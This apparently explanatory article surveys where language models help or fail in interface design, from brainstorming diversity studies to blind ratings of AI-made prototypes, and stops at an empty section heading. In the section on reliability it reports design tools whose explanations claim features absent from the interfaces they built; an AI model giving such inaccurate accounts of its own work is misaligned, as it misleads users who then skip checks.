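# Where language models are reliable in design work and where people must correct them

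## Stages of design work, the tools, and what correction means

Interface design is deciding what people see and can do on the screens of a website or app. Designers and web developers now do part of that work with large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They ask a model to suggest ideas, draw screens, write the code behind them, and look for faults in the result. Some mistakes in these jobs are more serious than others. A silly suggestion in a list of forty wastes a few seconds of reading, while a wrong total on a payment screen takes money from a customer. It therefore makes sense to consider each stage of the work separately before asking whether language models are good at design in general.

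### From a brief to a working app

Published accounts divide the design process into slightly different stages. *Beyond Automation* (2025), a study of how designers see AI in the early part of a project, lists research, ideation, prototyping and testing. *How Generative AI is reshaping UI/UX Design Workflows* (Kumar, Tu and Zallio, 2025) lists conceptualisation, prototyping, implementation and evaluation. Slightly finer stages are more useful for judging a model, because choosing an idea and working out every screen require different skills.

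Suppose a burger chain notices that customers using its food-ordering app give up halfway through an order, and it asks a small team to fix the problem. That request, with whatever the chain knows about its customers, is the brief. A good brief names the problem and the people who have it without assuming a solution.

The next stage is ideation, in which the team produces many candidate ideas, commonly by brainstorming, before choosing one. The team might write down a one-tap repeat of the last meal, or a shared basket for a group of friends. The ideas matter as a set, which should contain at least one worth pursuing and have high idea diversity, meaning that the ideas differ from one another. Bad ideas do little harm, because the team drops them. Mistakes matter more when the team chooses a concept, which has to fit facts that often appear in no document, such as how fast the kitchens work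 or what customers disliked about the last app.

In the next stage, detailed design, designers specify the exact layout, content, states and components of every screen so that developers can build it. Many teams do this in Figma, a shared drawing program for interfaces. The test tasks that Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026) built for *FigmaEval* from 84 public design files show how much this work involves. One of the files is for Foodgo, an app that takes the customer from browsing burgers to payment. The card for its four product-detail screens requires a photo, the full name, a rating, the preparation time, a description, controls for the portion, the price for that portion, and a spice scale from mild to hot, and it also specifies where the buttons lead.

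Such a card has no single correct design. From identical instructions, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol produced different product pages. One set the photo apart and packed the options into compact grids, while the other joined photo and description in a large card and laid the options out in rows. Huang and colleagues therefore score designs with a rubric, a written list of criteria with scoring levels. It has 22 criteria worth 53 points, of which 15 go to the organisation of information, 12 to layout and 10 to visual presentation. The other 16 cover ease of use, consistency and the tidiness of the Figma file. A design scores zero on one criterion if a destructive action, such as emptying the basket, looks like the default choice. It loses points on another if prices or order states contradict each other between screens. Layer names also count, since a colleague has to find things in the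 file later.

Developers then turn the screens into front-end code, the HTML, CSS and JavaScript that a browser runs to show a page and respond to the user. Good code reproduces the design on both phones and wide monitors, works for someone who uses only a keyboard, and keeps customers' data safe. A page can look right on the designer's screen and still fail all three requirements.

Review checks the user experience (UX) of the design or the running app, meaning how well it works for its users and how it feels to use. In a heuristic evaluation, an expert compares the interface with a list of usability principles, without test users. In a usability test, real people try to order a burger while someone watches. A good review finds the problems that would trouble customers and raises few that wouldn't.

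Design teams traditionally work from rough to finished versions because each stage costs more than the last. In *UX Roundup*, the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen (2026) lists the stages as sketch, wireframe (a bare layout without styling), mockup, prototype (a trial version to view and test, not to ship) and released product. Nielsen argues that AI tools have merged these stages, since a polished interactive prototype now costs almost nothing to make. He considers this the tools' biggest trap, because a team can become attached to an attractive screen before it has thought about structure and flow. The stages therefore remain useful as standards for judging a design, even when a tool merges them.

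### How a model draws a screen

A language model produces text a small piece at a time, predicting a likely continuation of everything so far. Someone who asks for ideas can read that text directly, but if they ask for a web page, the model writes HTML, CSS and JavaScript, which a browser then displays as a page.

To edit a Figma file, the model writes a short JavaScript program, which Figma runs to add frames, text and buttons to the file. The model can then request a screenshot and use it to write its next program. People usually call a language model that works in steps with tools like this a "design agent". In the tests by Huang and colleagues, an agent could repeat this loop for up to 90 minutes without human help, on jobs that averaged 9.3 screens.

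Many tools also explain their design choices to the user. The explanation and the interface are separate pieces of generated text, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that they agree.

### The tools and their dates

Chatbots are the most familiar kind of tool. *The role of large language models in UI/UX design* (Ahmed and Imran, 2025) dates the wide adoption of ChatGPT and similar systems to late 2022. Chatbots suit written work, such as lists of ideas, button labels or comments on a screenshot, and they can write code for the user to copy elsewhere.

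Prompt-to-interface generators turn a description into a page or a clickable prototype. One of the earlier ones is Vercel's v0, for which *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) gives a 2023 reference. *Usable but Conventional* (Romero, Wiese and colleagues, 2026) describes several more, including Lovable, which creates complete websites from a prompt, and Stitch, which also accepts images and exports front-end code. Claude Design, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, builds a first version from a description. The user can then comment on particular elements, edit the text directly or move sliders for spacing and colour. Claude Design can also read a company's code and design files and create a design system from them, which is the organisation's shared set of components, styles and rules for its interfaces. Making a clickable prototype used to mean drawing every state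 of every screen and wiring them together by hand, an Anthropic designer recalls in *How the product designer who built Claude Design uses it*.

Agents that edit Figma files are newer still. In March 2026 Figma opened its files to outside agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other software. Design Compass' *AI agent working directly on Figma Canvas* (2026) reports that agents such as Claude Code and Codex could now create and change components in a team's files, and that teams could supply "skills", text files with their design criteria and order of work. One such file, *figma-use* on skills.sh, requires an agent to load guidance on searching the design system before it makes any visible change. According to Design Compass' *Figma Unveils AI Agent Inside Canvas* (2026), Figma then announced its own built-in agent on 20 May 2026, to be released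 gradually as a beta.

Coding agents work inside a software project, where they read files, change them, run the program and try to fix what breaks. They grew out of tools that only completed a programmer's lines of code. Imteyaz and colleagues cite tools from GitHub Copilot in 2021 through Cursor in 2024 to Claude Code and OpenAI Codex in 2025. The boundaries between these kinds of tool are loose. Huang and colleagues, for example, ran all eleven of their models inside Claude Code, a coding agent, to edit Figma files.

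### What "reliable" can mean

People who call a tool reliable may mean different things. They may mean that most of its output is decent, that every output is good enough to use unchecked, or that its user would notice any faults, so that somebody repairs them before they reach a customer.

Detailed design needs a more reliable tool than brainstorming does, because every screen must be correct but only one idea has to be worth pursuing. Suppose a tool draws each screen correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent. It will then produce a nine-screen app without a fault in 0.95⁹, or about 63%, of attempts, so it can be a nuisance in detailed design. In brainstorming, a tool can be useful even if only one in ten of its ideas is worth pursuing, because a list of thirty contains at least one such idea with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. That figure assumes the thirty ideas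 are independent, but Imteyaz and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI assistance made people's ideas more alike.

People may also miss the faults, a possibility that neither calculation includes. Imteyaz and colleagues compared five tools' explanations of their designs with the 120 interfaces the tools produced. On average, about 25% of the stated design reasons had no counterpart in the interface, and the share rose to 34% for functional requirements. A founder who reads that a new app's tabs work from the keyboard has little reason to test them and may not know how. Nielsen similarly warns that Claude Design's output can be "confidently wrong" about timing and small interactions, neither of which a screenshot would show.

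How a person must correct an output depends on which of these kinds of reliability it lacks. The table lists four levels of correction, with examples from the ordering app.

| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Chooses among outputs and drops the rest | Keeps the shared basket out of thirty ideas |
| Editing | Repairs visible faults | Moves a burger photo that covers the price |
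| Audit | Looks for faults that do not show, by expert check or by test | Goes through checkout with the keyboard alone and finds that the payment button never responds |
| Redoing | Discards the output and starts again | Throws out an order flow that asks for payment before the customer has chosen a portion |

Selection works only if someone can tell a good output from a bad one, and editing works only if the fault is easy to see. Audit is often the most laborious of the four, because the person has to search the whole output without knowing whether it contains a fault. Redoing the work may well be quicker than a long repair when a tool can generate a replacement in minutes, though the replacement needs the same checks as the original.

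### Going wide and going deep

Well before the present tools existed, designers had formed a view about where language models help. In IDEO's *The Rules of Brainstorming Change When Artificial Intelligence Gets Involved. Here's How* (October 2020), Ben Syverson, a designer at the consultancy, described a brainstorm with OpenAI's language model GPT-3. He gave the model a real client problem, a banking app to get young people saving, and five sample ideas. It returned sober proposals, such as sharing a savings goal with friends. After a colleague suggested changing the prompt, it also proposed clowns who leap out of cash machines to discourage withdrawals. Syverson concluded that such models are valuable while a team is opening up its options but struggle once the team has to decide.

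*Design ideation with AI* (Tholander and Jonsson, 2023) is the best-known research version of this belief. It reports a workshop in which practising designers and design researchers developed concepts with the help of GPT-3. According to Romero and colleagues' summary, the case was the experience of families in emergency waiting rooms. Participants thought the model was better at breadth than depth. They found that it saved time, quickly mapped out the range of possible solutions and supplied first ideas, but they doubted that it could produce innovative, high-quality solutions on its own because its understanding of the context was shallow.

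This evidence consists of participants' impressions of GPT-3, which handled only text. It could not look at a screen or open a design file, so the workshop could hardly have tested detailed design, such as specifying every state of a checkout page. The participants also credited the model with identifying flaws in proposals, which does not fit easily with the idea that it only helps generate a wide range of options. Even so, their belief yields the hypothesis that language models are reliable for ideation but unreliable for detailed design because they lack context. If that is the cause, tools that read a company's code and design system should do noticeably better at detail.

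Research up to early 2025 did little to settle this. Kumar and colleagues reviewed 50 papers from 2020 to April 2025 and found wide use of generative AI in prototyping and creating visual assets, but limited use in early concept work and UX evaluation. Ideation, where models were supposed to do best, was therefore among the less examined stages. Stige and colleagues' earlier survey of 46 articles, as summarised by Ahmed and Imran, shows a similar concentration, with 35% of the articles on generating design solutions and 31% on automated development. The 38 studies that Ahmed and Imran reviewed together address nearly every stage. However, 18 of them used GPT-4, and the most recent date from early 2025, a year before outside agents could edit a Figma file.

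## Experiments on brainstorming with language models

In the GPT-3 workshop, designers gave their opinions of a model's ideas. Later experimenters gave people and models the same brief, collected the ideas and asked other people to rate them. None of the briefs in the main experiments was for an app. Most were for physical products, which people and models described in a sentence or a paragraph. Concepts for the burger app would take a similar form at the same stage.

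### Student ideas against GPT-4's

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) reports eight studies that used one brief, which asked for a physical product for college students that could sell for $50 or less. The researchers randomly selected 200 of the ideas that 50 students on an MBA course had produced in 2021, before language models were in common use. OpenAI's GPT-4 generated another 200 in May 2023, half from the instructions the students had received and half from a prompt that included six ideas that had done well in earlier classes. The article appeared in July 2026, when the model behind its main results was more than three years old.

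To measure quality, the researchers asked college-age Americans how likely they were to buy each product. About 20 people judged each idea on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to a percentage. Average purchase intent was 40.4% for the students' ideas, 46.4% for GPT-4's ideas when its prompt included no examples, and 49.3% when it did. The gap was wider among the 40 best-rated ideas, of which 35 came from GPT-4 and five from students.

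To test whether GPT-4 had simply written better sales copy, the researchers had it rewrite all 200 student ideas in its own style and showed both versions to a new panel. Rewriting raised purchase intent by 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance, and the data rule out an effect larger than 2.3 points. However, MBA students have some training in pitching, so GPT-4's prose might still give it an advantage over less practised writers. The new panel also gave the original student ideas 55.6%, while the first panel had given them 40.4%. A purchase-intent score is therefore meaningful only when compared with other scores from the same raters, and it shouldn't be read as a sales forecast.

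Another worry was that GPT-4 might be repeating existing products. A further panel rated the students' ideas at 40.6% for novelty and GPT-4's two sets at 36.7% and 36.1%, a real but small difference. The students and GPT-4 each produced 48 ideas above the median on both novelty and purchase intent. The students had many more unusual ideas that few would buy (69 against 34). GPT-4 had many more familiar ideas that people would buy (74 against 30), which made it a good source of sensible products on this brief.

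### Why the best idea matters most

Because a team drops its weak ideas, a list is worth about as much as its best entry. Terwiesch and colleagues therefore treat each idea as a random draw from a distribution of quality. If quality follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the expected quality of the best of n independent ideas is roughly

μ + σ√(2 ln n).

The best idea improves as the average rises, the spread widens and the list grows. Longer lists have diminishing returns, since going from 10 ideas to 100 raises the square root only from 2.15 to 3.03. The formula overestimates the best idea for short lists. The exact multipliers of σ, which the following example uses, are 1.54 for 10 ideas and 2.51 for 100.

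Suppose customers score ideas for the burger app out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10. A model writes 100 ideas that average 46, and a group of people writes 100 that average 40. If the ideas in each list are independent, the best one should score about 71 for the model and 65 for the people. But if the model's list is really ten concepts, each in ten wordings that customers score alike, its effective n is 10 and its best idea should score about 61. That is lower than the people's best, even though the model's average is higher. With these numbers, the model needs about 22 distinct concepts among its 100 ideas to match the people's best score.

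GPT-4 repeated itself in the student experiment but still produced 35 of the top 40 ideas. This count may overstate its advantage, because several of the 35 could be versions of one popular product, which a company can launch only once.

### Measuring how alike the ideas are

Researchers usually measure idea diversity with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, a·b / (|a||b|). It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The diversity of a set of ideas is one minus the mean cosine similarity over all pairs. In the student experiment, the vectors for an adjustable book holder and a laptop riser are close together, while the vector for a strap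 that carries a water bottle on a backpack is far from both.

On this measure, Terwiesch and colleagues scored the students' ideas at 0.773 and GPT-4's at 0.585 without examples and 0.572 with them. The six successful examples, which had slightly raised quality, also made the ideas slightly more alike. Part of the gap between the students and GPT-4 could come from style, because students write in the first person, ask questions and use slang, and an embedding model may treat these as differences in content. To check this, the researchers had another model rewrite all 400 ideas in one neutral voice, and between 80% and 90% of the gap remained. They also reanalysed data from three earlier studies, in which people and models had proposed business ideas, unusual uses for objects and consequences of imaginary events. The ideas produced with AI were less diverse in every comparison, though the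 gap ranged from small to very large.

Any two answers to the same question have something in common, so similarity scores need a baseline that accounts for this. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that a well-known 2025 claim, that language models are converging on the same outputs, lacked such a baseline. For that claim, researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the answers fell into two clusters. They compared how similar answers were within one prompt and across different prompts. The reanalysis instead uses a baseline of answer pairs that give different ideas in response to the same prompt. Much of the apparent convergence then disappears, although the pairs in the original test still passed the threshold for high similarity two to three times as often as the baseline pairs. The student experiment is less open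 to this objection because people and GPT-4 answered the same brief.

### Pooled knowledge and fixation

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives two separate causes for the similarity of a model's ideas. One is that the model pools everyone's knowledge. Each person knows a small and peculiar part of what there is to know, so a birdwatcher might propose a hiking app that follows seasonal migration, and a programmer who dislikes exercise might propose a game. A language model learns from the writing of millions of such people, but it learns a single combined distribution. Further training on the averaged preferences of human raters then pulls it towards common answers. Every new chat therefore draws ideas from about the same distribution.

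The other cause is fixation, in which an early idea constrains the ones that follow. People suffer from it too. If a model's first idea for a fitness product is a smart device that tracks progress, its later ideas tend to include sensors and tracking, because it continues from what it has already written.

To separate the two, Deng and colleagues asked 99 people to each suggest ten fitness products, one at a time, and ran 99 separate GPT-4o sessions in the same way. For their main measure, they had a model label each idea with a fitness goal, a psychological need and a product form, rather than using embeddings. The labels came from a list of 28 categories, which allows 810 combinations. For example, a portable dumbbell set for travellers counts as strength, convenience and traditional equipment. The people's 990 ideas covered 208 combinations, and GPT-4o's covered 89.

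First ideas show the effect of pooling because fixation cannot have affected them yet. The first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for ten GPT-4o sessions. The measure of fixation was how many new categories each further idea added within a session, which averaged 1.02 out of a possible three for both people and GPT-4o.

One session with GPT-4o thus produced about as wide a range of ideas as one person did, and the model fell short only when many sessions were compared with many people. This may explain why participants in the GPT-3 workshop praised the model's breadth, since a designer working alone compares the model's list with what one person could have written. If six designers at a company each ask the same chatbot the same question, the company gets a much narrower range of ideas than the designers would have produced themselves.

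### Remedies for similar ideas

If pooling is the problem, personas should help by starting each session from a different point. Deng and colleagues tried 99 founders and other well-known figures connected with fitness, and 99 ordinary people picked at random from a public collection, including a veterinary technician and a retired accountant. The famous personas raised GPT-4o's total from 89 combinations to 164, and the ordinary ones raised it to 208, the same as the human total. The researchers suggest that famous innovators often appear together in text, so their names lead the model to similar ideas.

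Ordinary personas, however, made fixation worse. The number of new categories per idea fell from 1.02 to 0.88, presumably because the model stayed in character. The researchers countered this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model lists ten short titles, revises them until no two are alike, and then writes full descriptions. This raised the rate to 1.35 without a persona and to 1.07 with one. A similar procedure did not help people, whose ideas covered slightly fewer combinations than before. A model can at least follow an instruction to drop a line of thought, which people find hard to do.

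Terwiesch and colleagues had tested a longer list of remedies on GPT-4o with their student brief. The table gives the diversity of 100 ideas generated with each remedy.

| How the ideas were produced | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Model takes on varied student personas | 0.757 |
| Model solves problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| Model must meet a random constraint, such as folding flat into an envelope | 0.735 |
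| Stepwise prompting | 0.698 |
| Model reads a random Shakespeare sonnet first | 0.686 |
| Plain request | 0.679 |
| Model makes each idea bolder, twice over | 0.575 |
| A fresh session for every idea | 0.452 |

The two worst results fit the account of pooling and fixation. Fresh sessions all start from the same popular ideas, and a model without access to its earlier ideas cannot avoid repeating them. Requests for bolder ideas led GPT-4o back to a few features that it treated as bold, particularly scents. Stranger personas did not consistently improve the results either. Mart​ian and sentient-cloud personas gave less varied products than a mixed group of students did, because their ideas differed from the human ones but resembled each other. The constraints that worked best were extreme but possible, such as requiring a product to work on the summit of Everest.

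Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, helped little. When Deng and colleagues raised it from 1.0 to 1.5, GPT-4o went from 89 combinations to 97, and at 2.0 the output was often gibberish.

The evidence for pooling ideas from several companies' models is mixed. In tests by Terwiesch and colleagues, a pool drawn equally from four models scored 0.763, which was not statistically different from the students' score. The best of the four models scored 0.756 alone, so the main benefit of pooling was that the user didn't have to find out which model was best. *IDEAFix* (2026), which tested prompts meant to break models out of familiar ideas, is less encouraging. Some prompts made single ideas more novel, but models from different providers kept proposing similar solutions and strongly favoured digital technology. That bias could mislead the burger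 chain, whose customers may be giving up for a reason that a new screen wouldn't fix.

Generating more ideas also helps. When Terwiesch and colleagues extended GPT-4o's list from 100 ideas to 1,000, the average distance from a student idea to the nearest model idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478 and was still falling. But the hardest student idea to match remained far from the nearest model idea, at 0.711. Even with a longer list, the model may never come near a few human ideas, and someone has to read all of it.

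### Do models now exceed human diversity?

Deng and colleagues conclude that ordinary personas and stepwise prompting together make a model's ideas more diverse than people's, but Terwiesch and colleagues find that a single model's ideas are still less diverse, even with help. The two groups used different measures, prompts and models, and additional tests by Deng and colleagues show how much each difference matters. Deng and colleagues repeated their experiment with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and, in August 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They also scored every set of ideas with an embedding measure, the average distance of an idea from the centre of all the others on a scale of 0 to 100.

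| Source of about 990 ideas | Combinations covered | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 11.6 |
| GPT-4o, plain request | 89 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o, personas and steps | 264 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain request | 63 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, personas and steps | 274 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, plain request | 68 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, personas and steps | 263 | 10.1 |

Whether models or people score higher depends on the measure. With personas and steps, all three models beat people on combinations but lose to them on embedding diversity, for the same ideas. Neither measure is clearly better. Embeddings are sensitive to wording. Two people's advice to eat more fruit scored a similarity of only 0.37, while a smart kettlebell and a smart skipping rope from a model scored 0.71 because both descriptions mention sensors, tracking and an app. Categories can miss differences between ideas,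 since two quite different running apps can receive the same three labels. The neutral rewriting of the student ideas suggests that style accounts for at most a fifth of a large gap, but a gap as small as 11.3 against 11.6 could easily be due to style.

Differences in prompts also explain some of the disagreement. Terwiesch and colleagues tested personas and stepwise prompting separately but never together. Personas alone brought GPT-4o close to the human level in both articles, so the results largely agree where the prompts are comparable. The model's lead over people also depends on how it generates its ideas. In a comparison of 83 people with 83 model sessions, the people covered 196 combinations. With the combined prompt, the model covered 240 when it planned all ten ideas at once, and 203 when it wrote them one at a time and revised them afterwards.

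The ranking is much the same for all three models in the table. The choice of model matters more when a user adds no special prompt. Terwiesch and colleagues tested models up to February 2025 and found that diversity improved over time, with exceptions such as OpenAI's o3-mini, which kept proposing desk organisers. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas were less varied than GPT-4o's, covering only 4.2 categories across ten sessions. Both findings may hold, because Terwiesch and colleagues sampled from long lists, in which a model has its earlier ideas in context, whereas the finding from Deng and colleagues covers only the first idea in each session.

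The results show that a plain request, even to a recent model, produces a narrower set of ideas than a group of people would. Good prompting closes most or all of that gap. Nobody has yet shown that the extra variety improves the best idea. Deng and colleagues measured how varied the ideas were, but did not establish how variety relates to usefulness and feasibility.

### When people brainstorm with a model

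Designers seldom use a model's list of ideas unchanged. They talk to the model and end up with ideas that are partly their own, and these may or may not be as narrow in range as the model's.

In 2025, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed five experiments in which other researchers had found that ChatGPT made people's ideas more creative. ChatGPT significantly reduced the diversity of ideas in 37 of 45 comparisons. One task was to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. Only 6% of the ideas from ChatGPT users were unique, Knowledge at Wharton reports, compared with 100% of the ideas from people working without it. Nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", according to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*. One experiment showed no clear drop in diversity, possibly because the task left little room for variety. Many participants also typed similar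 prompts, so some of the sameness came from the users.

The model's role in the conversation affects the outcome. In a 2025 experiment, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (*Partnering with Generative AI*, 2026) asked 486 people to find new uses for car parts such as cameras, sensors and speakers. GPT-4.1 rewrote participants' short ideas in one group, offered suggestions in another, and gave facts and analogies before asking questions in a third. A fourth group had an ordinary chatbot and a fifth had no model. Four people from a car maker's innovation department rated the results.

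Rewriting produced the best-rated ideas, followed by questions, and both led to higher ratings than working alone. Suggestions and the ordinary chatbot brought no significant improvement. To measure the effect on diversity, the researchers compared each person's first and final ideas. Questions moved ideas 0.07 further from the group's average starting idea on the cosine scale, while suggestions moved them 0.03 closer and rewriting 0.09 closer. One participant began with car cameras for video calls, then developed the idea into a personal security system after learning from GPT-4.1 that such cameras also work in the dark.

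The harm from suggestions depended on the task. In a second experiment, 640 people invented products for British students, and those who received suggestions produced more varied ideas than those whose ideas the model rewrote. Maier and colleagues think that a product brief makes people look for a real need, so suggestions inspire them instead of replacing their own thinking. Suggestions still did not raise quality. Questions raised quality in both experiments and produced more varied ideas than one-step rewriting, but required more work. In the first experiment, participants rated their mental effort at 60 out of 100 with questions and 41 with rewriting. In a sample of 20 conversations from the rewriting group, 90% of participants accepted the model's version and added nothing.

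*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) describes an older experiment in which more than 800 volunteers saw several examples of creative uses for everyday objects and then suggested one of their own. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT-3.5, the volunteers' ideas differed more from one another but were no more creative. The volunteers did not converse with the model. AI ideas seem to affect people who read them and then think for themselves differently from people who ask a model for an answer and hand that in.

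### From a well-rated idea to a working one

All these ratings are of ideas on paper. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested what happens when people carry ideas out. They gave each of 43 researchers a project idea in language technology, assigned at random within the topics that researcher preferred. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments, and each wrote a short paper on the results. Other experts then reviewed the work without knowing whether an expert or the agent had written the idea.

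Before the ideas were carried out, reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the experts' ideas 4.8. Afterwards, the model's ideas scored 4.1 for effectiveness, while the experts' ideas still scored 4.8. Overall ratings fell from 5.4 to 3.4 for the model's ideas and from 4.6 to 4.0 for the experts'. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures used in both rounds of review. The model's ideas also had lower final scores on all four, but these differences were not statistically significant when each idea was counted once. The experiment therefore shows that the model's ideas lost their initial advantage, but it remains uncertain whether they were worse than the experts' ideas in the end.

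Scores before and after the work were only weakly related in most cases. This weakens the best-of-n argument, which assumes that the team can recognise its best idea. If the correlation between a team's judgement and an idea's true quality is r, picking the favourite from n ideas gains only r times as much as picking the true best. In the burger example, a team with perfect judgement would pick an idea 25 points above the average of a list of 100 independent ideas. With a correlation of 0.3, the gain falls to about 7.5 points, and a longer list helps little if the team cannot judge the ideas.

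The projects in the study by Si and colleagues were technical research, the model dates from 2024, and the researchers could change details of an experiment but not the core method. Design teams change their concepts all the time, so they can rescue an idea that would have failed in that study. The size of the drop is therefore a poor guide for apps, but the direction is probably the same, because a short description leaves out the conditions that an idea meets in practice. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also notes that early studies of research ideas found the models' proposals novel but often less feasible or well grounded than people's. Nobody tested feasibility in the student experiment. The instructions to both GPT-4 and the students said that the product need not be clearly feasible, and the raters judged only whether they would buy it.

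### What a person has to do with the ideas

The team's first job is to widen the range of ideas deliberately, before there is anything to correct. At the burger chain, each member of the team could write down a few reasons why customers abandon their orders before anyone uses a chatbot. The model can then propose solutions to each, much as GPT-4o did with the students' problems. The team can also run separate sessions in which the model plays different customers, such as a nurse ordering on a night break or a father paying for five people, with stepwise prompting in each session. Deng and colleagues recommend judging a set of personas by how far apart their first ideas are, which takes a few minutes to check. If the team wants to develop its own ideas, it can ask the model for questions first and for rewrites later.

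The team should begin selection by merging duplicates. Forty ideas may turn out to be only twelve distinct ones, and the team can then see whether it needs more. People who resemble the customers are better placed than the team to choose among the ideas. Early ratings are only weakly linked to results, however, so there is reason to keep several concepts, and prototypes are now cheap enough to make that practical.

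A prototype can show that customers like an idea, but someone still has to check whether the business can deliver it, because a well-written paragraph gives no sign of what is missing. For the shared basket, that means asking the payment provider whether five people can split one bill, and asking the kitchen what happens when the fifth person adds a burger after the first four are on the grill.

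## Blind ratings and expert reviews of AI-made interfaces

Once a team has chosen a concept, an AI tool can draw its screens from a description in minutes. Researchers have judged the results in two main ways. Some hide who made each design and ask people to rate it or to choose between two. Others take the brief for a real product and have experts judge whether the design meets it. AI-made screens have generally done better in the first kind of test than in the second.

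### Student ratings with the authorship hidden

Romero and colleagues compared AI and human prototypes. They gave five AI tools the same one-sentence request for a desktop system that uses a chat screen to propose teaching activities for autistic students. UX Pilot (a Figma plugin), Uizard, Stitch, Lovable and Magic Patterns each produced one prototype. A researcher with UX design experience made five more for the same system without AI. Then 92 students, nearly all of them in computer science, rated all ten without knowing which were made with AI.

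The students rated each prototype with the UEQ-S, the short version of the User Experience Questionnaire. It has eight pairs of opposite terms, and for each pair the rater marks a point on a scale from −3 to +3. Four pairs measure pragmatic quality, which is roughly usability: obstructive or supportive, complicated or easy, inefficient or efficient, confusing or clear. The other four measure hedonic quality, or how stimulating the product is: boring or exciting, not interesting or interesting, conventional or inventive, usual or leading edge. Averages between −0.8 and 0.8 count as neutral.

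The prototype from UX Pilot had the highest overall score, 0.72, just ahead of a human one at 0.70. Human prototypes also had the two lowest scores, 0.12 and 0.11. The published scores average 0.43 for the AI prototypes and 0.37 for the human ones. That difference is much smaller than the spread within each group, and all ten scores fall in the neutral band.

In *Usable but Conventional*, by Romero and colleagues, students rated the human prototypes as no more inventive, on average, than the AI ones. On the scale from conventional to inventive, the AI prototypes averaged −0.40 and the human ones −0.52. On the scale from usual to leading edge, the averages were −0.46 and −0.62. The human prototypes were very slightly ahead on the four usability items together, at about 1.1 against 1.0. Differences this small may well be chance, and the article's statistical tests compare individual prototypes,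 not the two groups. The students found all ten designs fairly usable and seven of them rather conventional. The other three, from Uizard, UX Pilot and the human designer, scored close to zero on both originality scales.

The study is also weak evidence about human designers in general, because one person made all five human prototypes. A different designer's prototypes could have been rated much higher or lower. The study also used only one brief, for a product that few of the raters would ever use. A special-needs teacher might have objected to things that a computer science student would not notice.

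All participants also saw the prototypes in the same order, so the effect of a design cannot be separated from the effect of its position. Prototype A did very well and prototype J came last. If the letters follow the order of presentation, tiredness could explain part of that difference. The students saw only still screens they could not click on, so their scores for "efficient" are guesses about how the system would behave.

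### How much AI designs resemble one another

A rater who sees only one screen cannot tell how many other products have the same layout. In the brainstorming experiments, a model's individual ideas often seemed good while the whole set was repetitive, and the same may be true of screens. *Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing designs in pairs. It used 160 web pages from each of 15 recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, along with human designs for the same briefs.

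Each pair of briefs shared a goal and type of page but differed in business and content. For example, one might ask for a burger chain's order history and the other for a library's loan history. The briefs left visual style and the organisation of information entirely to the designer, so many designs were possible. In a separate example, Rusia and colleagues counted 51 different structures that a competent designer could defend for a screen on which a clinic manages staff permissions, even with the colours, navigation and components already fixed.

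To compare two pages, their program cuts each into parts such as navigation bars and tables, then matches the parts that look most alike. The researchers trained it to ignore changes in wording, icons and spacing, and to detect when elements are removed, reordered or regrouped. It compares colours separately. It then gives the two pages a distinctiveness score, where 0 means they have the same design. The researchers tested the program on 100 pairs of pages that people had labelled as distinct or not distinct. When they compared a distinct pair with a non-distinct pair, the distinct pair had the higher score 85% of the time.

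| Measure | 15 models | Human designs |
|---|---|---|
| Originality: difference from other models' designs for the same brief | 0.592 | 0.764 |
| Creative range: difference between the two designs for a pair of briefs | 0.581 | 0.902 |
| Appropriateness: share of the brief's criteria that a design met | 93.4% to 99.2% | 98.0% |

The models met their briefs about as well as the human designers did, but their pages were much more alike. No model reached the human score for originality or creative range. GPT-6 Astra was the most original of the 15 models but had the narrowest creative range, which suggests that it has a recognisable house style, with pages that are unlike other models' pages but much like each other. This could be an advantage within a single product, where the screens should match, but it is a drawback for an agency that needs distinct designs for many clients.

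The size of the gap is uncertain for two reasons. First, the human designers adapted published designs from public galleries, so the two designs in a pair could start from quite different sources. The designs in a human pair differed more from each other (0.902) than a model's designs for two unrelated tasks did (0.811). A single designer working without references might repeat herself much more. Second, the originality score for people measures only their distance from the models. It would be high even if all the human designers had drawn similar pages, as long as the models' pages were different.

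The models were not told to vary their designs, and such instructions made a large difference in brainstorming. All the researchers work for Kombai, a company that sells AI products for interface design. Still, every model fell far short of the humans, so the finding that default designs are repetitive is probably right even if the figures overstate how varied human designs are.

This is compatible with the student ratings, because a page can be quite unlike the others in a set and still seem ordinary. Rusia and colleagues measured whether screens differed from one another, while Romero and colleagues asked whether a screen seemed inventive. One designer's screens seemed no more inventive than those from five tools. A distinctive page is also not necessarily better. For example, customers who have ordered food in other apps will find the basket more quickly if it is where they expect it.

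### Votes on which design is better

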